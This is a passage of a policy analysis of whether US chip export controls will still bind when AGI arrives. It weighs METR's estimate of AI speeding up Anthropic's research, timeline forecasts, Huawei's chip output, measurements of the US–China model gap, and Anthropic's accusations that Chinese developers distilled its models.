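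The estimate depends a good deal on METR's analytical choices. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary of the assessment. Adding models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's models also now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure.

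METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Part of the evidence comes from informal polls of Anthropic's staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier. But a company whose researchers were 12 times as productive should be progressing much more than twice as fast, unless something else holds it back. Either the staff overestimate, or most of their time savings are in work that doesn't limit progress. METR also found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

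Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said details of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and that many of METR's conclusions match his own. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

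The assessment's implications for chip controls are unclear. If Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, a country with fewer chips might be able to do the same. But AI systems that do research also run on chips, and a developer with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many of them. If AI does most of the research, a country with fewer chips would also have fewer researchers. METR saw no significant bottleneck in compute for training or experiments over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work and isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of this question.

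### What the forecasts say

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, responded to METR within a week. It uses two milestones. The earlier, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI researchers. The later, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is closer to AGI: AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect SAR in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

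Two other forecasts draw on larger groups. The forecasting site Metaculus combines the predictions of well over a thousand users. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a Forecasting Research Institute survey of a panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
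|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a few set tests, including a Turing test and a school maths exam | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "General AI": harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
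| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | The same | 2050 |

The institute's dates are medians, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert puts the chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists by then at 80 per cent.

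In three months, Eli Lifland of AI Futures moved his median forecast for SAR from about 2030 to 2027. The group infers from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. In August, its most aggressive model had given that a chance of less than 4 per cent. The group supports the new date with several calculations. A straight-line extension of recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running, gives SAR in July or September 2027. Extending the staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028, and extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027. The group's full model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

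The agreement among these calculations is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rest on METR's estimate or on other data from Anthropic. If the true acceleration is nearer 1.4, several of the dates move later together. The same forecasters have also changed their forecasts before. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that replaces human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75. The group now estimates that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be true, since the first covers a range of published measures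 and the second covers research inside a single company, but the newest date isn't settled.

Mowshowitz thinks others should have expected METR's result. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

### Why the forecasts differ by decades

Some of the gap comes from differing definitions. An AI can automate AI research while still falling short of good lawyers, auditors and managers, but the institute's definition requires it to beat strong professionals in every such occupation. A single occupation that is hard to automate could delay that date by many years. The earlier milestone, automating AI research, probably matters more for the controls. Once AI does the research, a lead in compute could matter more, and the safety decisions the lead is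 supposed to allow would have to come at about that time.

The forecasters also disagree about what happens after AI begins to help with research. If better AI quickly produces still better AI, SAR and TED-AI may be months apart. If ideas get harder to find or experiments take too much compute, research could be automated gradually while overall progress stays close to its old rate. Past data can't settle this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several curves against four measures of capability and found that progress had sped up on three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Two separate straight lines fitted those three measures best, which looks more like one jump to a faster rate than continuous acceleration. However, METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so it already includes the arrival of reasoning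 models, and the speed-up at Anthropic comes on top of that.

People who accept the same data can extrapolate it differently. The AI Futures Project's original model relied on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of programming tasks AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to replace human programmers, and that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will steepen. Forecast dates can differ vastly depending on whether it does.

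The institute's survey also predates METR's report, so its respondents could not have taken the report into account. Their forecasting record is another reason to discount the late dates somewhat. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. But 18 months is a short test, and people who missed a burst of progress on benchmarks may still be right that AI will take decades to master every occupation.

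### How long Chinese chipmaking will fall short

The controls stop binding when Chinese factories can supply what Chinese developers would otherwise buy from abroad. The factories could do this without matching American output, because American developers invest about 7.5 times as much as Chinese ones, who could therefore pay for only about 13 per cent as much compute. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

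How soon China closes that gap depends on how fast Huawei grows compared with Nvidia. The table starts both companies from 2026 and is only an illustration, because it ignores other chipmakers on both sides.

| Huawei's growth compared with Nvidia's | Share of Nvidia's output in 2028 | In 2030 | In 2035 | First year above 13 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent faster each year | 9% | 20% | Over 100% | 2029 |
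| 25 per cent faster each year | 6% | 10% | 30% | 2032 |
| The same | 4% | 4% | 4% | Never |

If Chinese companies spent a quarter as much as American ones, the bar would rise to 25 per cent, which the first path would reach in 2031 and the second in 2035. The controls could also bind on training for longer than these totals suggest, because slower chips are less useful for training than for serving users.

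Recent growth looks more like the bottom row, or worse. Even with assumptions generous to Huawei, the Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei's output would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. Beijing's support will probably keep Huawei's output growing, but Nvidia's is growing very fast too.

Manufacturing is one reason for the shortfall. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's Ascend chips without ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which can print very fine circuits in a single pass. It uses older machines instead and prints the same layer several times. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error, so the factory makes fewer chips and more of them fail. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that about 40 per cent of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from 20 per cent a year earlier, and that Huawei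 was aiming for 60. Going from 40 to 60 per cent would yield 50 per cent more working chips from the same number of wafers, but a factory can make that gain only once. Repeated printing probably can't take SMIC much beyond the generation of chips that TSMC began to mass-produce in 2025.

Memory may be an even tighter limit. Huawei's Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the United States has restricted foreign supplies to China since December 2024. In September 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, could produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for about 250,000 of these chips. That is less than a third of the number of AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025. Huawei has announced its own memory, so this limit could ease well before the one on lithography.

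The long-run answer depends mostly on whether China can build EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. China can go faster because it knows the method works and has hired former ASML engineers. Still, SMEE, China's best-known maker of lithography machines, had almost no market share in 2025 after more than twenty years in business.

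An optimist about Chinese chipmaking would expect usable EUV machines around 2030, better memory before then, and a path like the table's top row. A pessimist would expect SMIC to rely on repeated printing well into the 2030s while Nvidia moves further ahead. On either view, the controls would very probably still bind in 2028, and the two views differ most about the early 2030s and after.

### Combining the two estimates

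This illustrative example splits the future into three periods and, for each one, multiplies the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance that the controls still bind. Two readers use the same figures for the controls, but the first finds METR's report persuasive and the second puts more weight on the institute's panel.

| Period | Controls still bind | AGI arrives, first reader | Product | AGI arrives, second reader | Product |
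|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–29 | 90% | 40% | 36% | 10% | 9% |
| 2030–34 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 2035 or later, or never | 10% | 30% | 3% | 65% | 6.5% |
| Total | | | 54% | | 28% |

The first reader thinks AGI is slightly more likely than not to arrive while the controls bind, and the second thinks this is unlikely. Their disagreement about AGI dates alone changes the probability by almost a factor of two. The argument for the controls also needs four other premises to be true.

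The 10 per cent for the last period is the most debatable figure. A pessimist about Chinese chipmaking might put it at 30 per cent, which would raise the first reader's total to 60 per cent and the second's to 41 per cent. Chinese lithography is therefore the most important factor for people who expect AGI late, but it matters little for those who expect it soon.

The example also assumes that Washington keeps the controls in place, and it applies to the controls as a whole. A new ban on chipmaking machines would have no effect before 2030, so the first row doesn't count towards its value. That leaves 18 per cent for the first reader and 19 for the second. The two readers disagree sharply about the value of the existing controls, but their AGI dates give them almost no reason to disagree about new machine bans.

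### News that should change either estimate

Evidence from a second company would be especially useful for estimating when AGI will arrive. Outside evaluators with similar access might find that AI was also doubling the pace of research at OpenAI or Google. That finding would be perhaps three times as likely if AGI arrives by 2029 as if it comes later, so it would raise the second reader's 10 per cent for 2027–29 to 25, and the total from 28 to about 38. Anthropic's own report on its pace, which McCandlish promised for the weeks after METR's, should count for much less, because METR has already seen most of the data behind it. Higher productivity claims from staff should count for almost nothing.

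An AI that improved a major training run without human direction would be strong evidence that AGI will arrive early, since METR found that AI can't yet do this. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the odds of AGI by 2029 should fall, perhaps by half. They should fall less if developers have deliberately slowed down, because the AI Futures forecast assumes they won't.

Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is the best single indicator to watch on the Chinese side. A fall to 2 per cent in 2027 would roughly double the odds that the controls still bind in 2032, while a rise to 6 per cent would divide those odds by about three. A Chinese EUV machine that made AI chips in commercial quantities before 2029 would be stronger evidence against, dividing the odds by perhaps five. A prototype announcement would be weak evidence, because Beijing has reason to publicise one whether or not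 a factory could use it.

Chip prices inside China are another way to check whether the controls still bind. While they do, buyers should pay well above the world price for smuggled Nvidia chips. If that premium disappeared while smuggling stayed just as difficult, it would suggest that Chinese chips had become good enough to replace Nvidia's.

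## Estimating the American lead and the part of it that rests on chips

Even if AGI arrives while the controls still limit China's supply of chips, they help safety only if that shortage keeps Chinese models behind American ones. Published estimates of the gap run from a few weeks to more than a year. Some of that spread comes from poor data, but people also use the word "gap" for several different quantities.

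### Four ways to state the gap

The American lead usually means the number of months since the best American models first matched today's best Chinese ones. Analysts can calculate this backward-looking gap from past results. The forward-looking gap, which is how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American models, must be forecast. The two gaps are equal if both countries improve at the same steady rate. If the Americans improve faster, the forward-looking gap is longer.

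Either gap can be measured between released models or between the best models inside the companies. For safety, the forward-looking gap between unreleased models matters most, because it is roughly how long American developers could pause development before a Chinese rival caught up. It is also the hardest to estimate, since outsiders seldom know which models a company is using internally.

Comparing Moonshot's Kimi K3 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how far estimates of the lead diverge. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, and selected partners received it on 7 April. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated all the figures below in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, except the last, which adds the six weeks of internal use.

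| How the gap is stated | Months |
|---|---|
| Backward-looking, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Backward-looking, Epoch AI's index, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Backward-looking, Epoch AI's index, fitted trend lines | 6.1 |
| Forward-looking, from Mythos Preview's release | 11 (8.7 to 14.4) |
| Forward-looking, from its first known internal use | About 12.4 |

The two indexes differ because they weight tests differently. Artificial Analysis, a research firm, gives 58 per cent of its weight to short coding problems and to tasks in which a model acts as an agent, and K3 is strong at both. Epoch AI's index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to give each model an ability score and each benchmark two numbers: the ability needed to score 50 per cent, and how sharply results rise with ability. Epoch chooses the values that best reproduce all the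 known results. A hard benchmark that separates strong models therefore counts for more than one that nearly every model passes.

The scores behind the table are uncertain. K3's 155.5 is scaling01's own calculation from the first available benchmarks, with a 90 per cent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. OpenAI's models have been gaining about 14.3 points a year, so that interval spans more than three and a half months of progress at their pace. Mythos Preview's 161 is a conversion from Anthropic's own version of the index.

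### What the tests have found

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Part of this variation arises because the backward-looking gap is smallest on the day a Chinese developer releases a new best model, and then grows by a month every month until the next one. Estimates published soon after such a release therefore tend to be low.

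Government testers have concentrated on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On a longer exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. These results put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The institute warns that they don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview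 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

In July the institute tested K3 together with CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
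|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Score on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 24% | 32% | Not given in the text |
| Flaws used to run the attacker's own code | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the American leaders, above all at the last and most dangerous step of an attack. The assessment's text doesn't give this gap in months. Chris McGuire interprets the results as a gap of about six months, and estimates the gap across all abilities at six to eight months, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). The six-month estimate should have wide error bars because K3's overall cyber score is based only on the 41 Chrome flaws, while the other models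 were also tested in other areas of hacking.

Later estimates are similar. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on an Epoch AI index of hacking ability. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the leading public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. K3 had ranked third on that index in July, but Artificial Analysis had since changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, which may explain some of the fall. The nine-month gap in the Tom's Hardware headline is a projection of what may happen if limits on chips and copying work, not a measurement.

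### How the measurements mislead

Several reports say the American lead has almost vanished. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports Stanford University's finding that the best American model led by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), put the gap at 6 per cent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October.

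A small percentage gap in these scores can correspond to many months. K3's estimated score on Epoch AI's index is only 3.4 per cent below Mythos Preview's, but at OpenAI's pace that gap takes more than four months to close. The percentage also depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point. Adding 1,000 to every score would make the percentage much smaller but leave the gap in months unchanged. On tests with a maximum score, the leading models also bunch together as they approach it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues against using one fixed set of benchmarks for models of every period.

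Benchmark tuning makes the American lead look smaller. Developers can train on problems like those in public tests, sometimes without meaning to, so scores rise faster than general ability. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. His analysis predates GLM-5.2, but an American government study from May found a similar gap.

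Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking or advanced mathematics. K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems.

Unreleased models also bias the estimate downward. Epoch AI's table lists OpenAI's o3 as announced on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Counting from the release instead of the announcement takes almost four months off the American lead, though o3 may have improved in between. Chinese developers have internal models too, but ChinaTalk cites evidence that they release them sooner, and therefore adds two months to the lead. That figure is one author's judgement, and it may be too low, because METR found that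 much of Anthropic's recent speed-up appears only in unreleased models.

Seven months is therefore a sensible estimate of the lead for released models, and eight to ten months for the best models in existence. Some errors make the lead look larger than it is. AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it didn't try to get the most out of them.

### From a compute ratio to months

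IFP estimates the lead from compute instead of test results. According to ChinaTalk, it starts with the 16-fold compute ratio, which counts chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, and uses the past relation between compute and capability to convert that ratio into a lead of about 13 months. 80,000 Hours also gives 13 months but appears to be repeating IFP, so it adds no independent support. IFP campaigns for stricter chip controls, which is another reason to check how it converts compute into months.

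A simple calculation can do this. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by how much better algorithms get out of it. Suppose that it grows tenfold a year at the frontier. A developer with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is then one year behind, and a developer with a hundredth is two years behind. In general:

months of lead = 12 × ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

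Here ln is the natural logarithm. If, for example, compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, combined growth is 15-fold. A ratio of 16 then gives a lead of 12 × 2.77 / 2.71, or 12.3 months, close to IFP's figure. Each halving of the ratio takes about three months off the lead, whether China doubles its compute or American developers give up half of theirs in a slowdown. If Chinese developers lost a quarter of their compute, the ratio would rise to about 21 and the lead would grow by 1.3 months.

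The answer is sensitive to both inputs.

| Yearly growth | Ratio 5 | Ratio 7.5 | Ratio 16 | Ratio 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 12.0 | 15.0 | 20.7 | 22.8 |
| 10-fold | 8.4 | 10.5 | 14.4 | 15.9 |
| 15-fold | 7.1 | 8.9 | 12.3 | 13.6 |
| 30-fold | 5.7 | 7.1 | 9.8 | 10.8 |

Faster AI progress means the same gap in capability amounts to fewer months of lead, because the gap takes less time to close. People who expect AI to speed up its own development should therefore expect the same chip advantage to produce a shorter lead, unless the speed-up happens mainly in the United States.

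The estimate also depends on which compute ratio is used. A Federal Reserve analysis cited in Just Security gives the United States 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 per cent, a ratio of about 5. At 15-fold growth, that ratio implies a lead of roughly seven months, which matches the gap Epoch AI measured. But national totals include many chips that the leading developers never use, which is why the AI Futures Project, starting from a fivefold national advantage, expects a lead of only three to six months. The match with Epoch AI's figure is therefore weak evidence for the formula, since another plausible ratio would have given a different answer.

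### Does more compute really mean a longer lead?

If American developers have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones and growth is 15-fold a year, their lead should be about 12 months. A lead of seven months would mean that Chinese developers get about 3.3 times as much from each unit of compute as American ones. If correcting for tuned benchmarks and unreleased models raises the estimated lead to nine months, that factor falls to 2.1, so the correction would account for a good part of the apparent Chinese advantage in efficiency.

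The most popular explanation is that a shortage of chips has made Chinese developers more inventive. DeepSeek has invented methods that save a great deal of computing, and by Epoch AI's rough estimates it trained its R1 model with a tenth of the compute used for OpenAI's o1. But developers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of chips, produced modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. DeepSeek also publishes much of its work, so American developers can use it.

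Talent doesn't clearly favour China either. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that more than half of the world's leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the field's main conference. But many of them work in the United States, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices.

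Ideas also spread from the leader to its followers through published papers, job changes and gossip. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI doubts that this could offset a tenfold compute gap. Ideas flow in both directions, and a company that copies a method immediately still needs perhaps three months to train a new model. The formula already assumes that both sides use equally good algorithms, so any delay in China's copying would make the American lead longer than the formula predicts. That leaves training on American models' outputs as the main candidate for explaining the missing months.

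Diminishing returns to compute don't by themselves shorten the American lead in months. If each tenfold increase in compute adds less ability than the one before, the difference in scores shrinks, but the follower still needs the same time to reach the leader's effective compute. The lead in months would shrink only if American developers stopped scaling up, or if something other than compute, such as good training data, became the main limit.

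Compute alone is not enough to produce a lead. According to Epoch AI's speculative estimates, xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, which OpenAI released four weeks later. By the formula, xAI should have been about nine months ahead, but Grok 4 scored 2.6 points lower than GPT-5. A single pair of companies can easily depart from a trend, and the formula works better for comparing the best of several companies in each country. It should still count as a rough guide, with an error of several months either way.

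### How much of the lead the controls account for

If spending alone determined the compute ratio, the ratio would be about 7.5 and the formula would give a lead of 8.9 months instead of 12.3, so the controls would account for 3.4 months. If Chinese companies had also spent the $34 billion that ByteDance and Alibaba apparently had ready for H200s, the ratio would be about 5.6 and the controls would account for about 4.6 months.

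The effect looks smaller when estimated from chip prices. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies 60 per cent more than it would without the controls. If so, the same budget would have bought 1.6 times as much compute without them, a difference worth about two months of the American lead.

It is therefore reasonable to estimate that the controls have added two to five months to the American lead so far. The American advantage in compute can explain all of the measured lead, but the controls explain less than half of that advantage. Critics who say the United States would lead anyway are probably right, though two to five months could still matter a great deal if the whole lead is only seven to ten.

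### Is a lead of 12 to 24 months attainable?

Anthropic claims that a lead of 12 to 24 months is attainable by 2028, but only if Washington stops chip smuggling and the renting of chips abroad, tightens the rules on chipmaking machines, and curbs adversarial distillation. The paper gives no calculation for the range.

If compute grows 15-fold a year, a 12-month lead from compute alone requires a compute ratio of 15, an 18-month lead requires 58, and a 24-month lead requires 225. Leading American developers already have a ratio of 15. They would have a 12-month lead if Chinese developers could no longer learn from American models' outputs, and a little over a month more if Chinese developers also lost all their rented chips. The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible, but only if enforcement succeeds almost everywhere.

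The upper end requires the ratio to keep growing. Anthropic expects it to, because AI plays a growing role in AI research and Huawei's output is shrinking relative to Nvidia's. If American effective compute grew 15-fold a year and Chinese effective compute tenfold, the lead would lengthen by 1.8 months a year. Starting from 13.6 months, it would reach about 17 months after two years. A lead of 24 months by 2028 would require a much larger difference in growth rates. The AI Futures Project expects the gap to stay about the same size. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and sees some reasons it could widen.

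Some of the difference between today's seven months and Anthropic's range also comes from how the gap is defined. Anthropic's favourable scenario uses a forward-looking gap, in which China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. On that measure, scaling01 already projects 11 months for Mythos Preview, so Washington could reach "12 months" with a fairly small improvement on the present position.

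### What would show that the lead is changing

A useful test of whether the American lead is growing, rather than holding steady or shrinking, is when a Chinese model first scores 161 on Epoch AI's index, the estimated score for Mythos Preview. The trend points to March 2027, with a 90 per cent band from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. If no Chinese model reaches 161 by 18 June 2027, a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of a growing lead seems fair. If one reaches it before 28 December 2026, the ratio should be about 1 to 3.

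Repeated government tests would be nearly as informative if the testers use the same tasks each time and keep them private. A Chinese model that trails by nine months or more on the tasks where GLM-5.2 trailed by four months would justify perhaps 3 to 1. A new record low in the percentage gap on public benchmarks should hardly move the estimate. A sudden jump in the public gap should also hardly move it if the jump comes from an American company releasing a model that its staff have used for months, because the lead between the best existing models, including unreleased ones, was already that large.

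Whether chips cause the change is harder to tell, because American developers restricted copying at about the same time as the US government restricted renting. Comparing Chinese companies with one another would help, because the limits on copying affect them all. By the formula, a developer that loses half its compute should slip by about three months relative to one that loses none. If Moonshot and Alibaba, which rely more on foreign data centres, slip by about that much relative to DeepSeek and Zhipu, the odds that compute drives the lead should roughly triple.

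## Subtracting what China gains by training on American models' outputs

Leading Chinese developers have about a sixteenth of the compute of leading American ones, yet their released models trail by only about seven months. Distillation, or training on American models' outputs, may partly explain why the gap is so small. Any time China gains this way shortens the lead that the chip controls are supposed to create.

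### How a model learns from another model's answers

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in text from much of the internet. In post-training, it first learns to imitate good worked answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it attempts hard problems many times and the training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions.

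To distil, a developer sends questions to a stronger model, saves the replies and trains its own model to predict them. In the original 2015 technique, the student model learned the teacher's probabilities for every possible output, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Commercial services don't reveal those probabilities, so developers who distil from them today get only text. That text can include step-by-step reasoning, or a record of actions such as opening a file, changing a line of code and running a test.

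Training on copied answers also gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. If a model solves hard problems only once in every 10,000 attempts, it has almost no successes to learn from. If imitation raises its success rate to one in 20, 10,000 attempts produce 500 successes. The leader has no stronger model to imitate, so it must do more of this trial and error itself. American developers now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times.

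CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how developers also use a stronger model to remove errors from training data and to grade a weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large piece of software still works properly after translation into another programming language.

Around the time of its R1 model, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. This shows that a model can gain a good deal of reasoning ability by training on a stronger model's outputs. It is weaker evidence of how much a large Chinese model would gain from a slightly better American one, because DeepSeek's small model was much further behind the model it learned from.

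Distillation is also cheap. Lambert estimated that the copying Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At the $50 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for its Fable model, 400 billion tokens would cost $20 million, while a training run for a leading model costs hundreds of millions.

But imitation teaches a model what its teacher can already do, so it doesn't by itself put a follower ahead of the leader. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, gave this as a reason when he told his staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. A follower can still get ahead by adding its own reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that Anthropic's Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he credits much of that to training on Opus's outputs. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even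 if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) gives another example, the hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. However, British government testers found that its successor, GLM-5.2, only matched American models from four months earlier.

### What the accusers have documented

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these and DeepSeek for 150,000. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported about 190 million exchanges by five companies. The September counts cover periods of very different lengths, so the daily averages are easier to compare. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that both were active throughout the three months.

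| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million | 20,000 |

At its July rate, DeepSeek generated as many exchanges in about four hours as Anthropic had attributed to it in the whole February disclosure.

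The number of exchanges differs from the number of training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed Claude's answers off as their own models' work, and saved some of the exchanges for training. The totals also omit some copying. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and Anthropic believes MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller of American models and harvest the conversations of the reseller's customers. The totals don't include copying from OpenAI or Google either.

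Outsiders can't check these counts, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in them. Anthropic has itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). The settlement doesn't make Anthropic's accusations less likely to be true, but it helps explain why, according to Hindustan Times, few Chinese researchers think distillation is wrong.

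Other evidence makes large-scale copying very probable, though Anthropic's exact numbers are less certain. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), a Brazilian report. The agencies don't sell AI models, but they may have relied on logs from companies that do. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, found Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how to distil the reasoning of leading models.

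Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry rejects the American government's accusation as baseless in fact and in law. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Their denial is narrower than the ministry's and could be true even of a company that copied a great deal.

### How many months copying is worth

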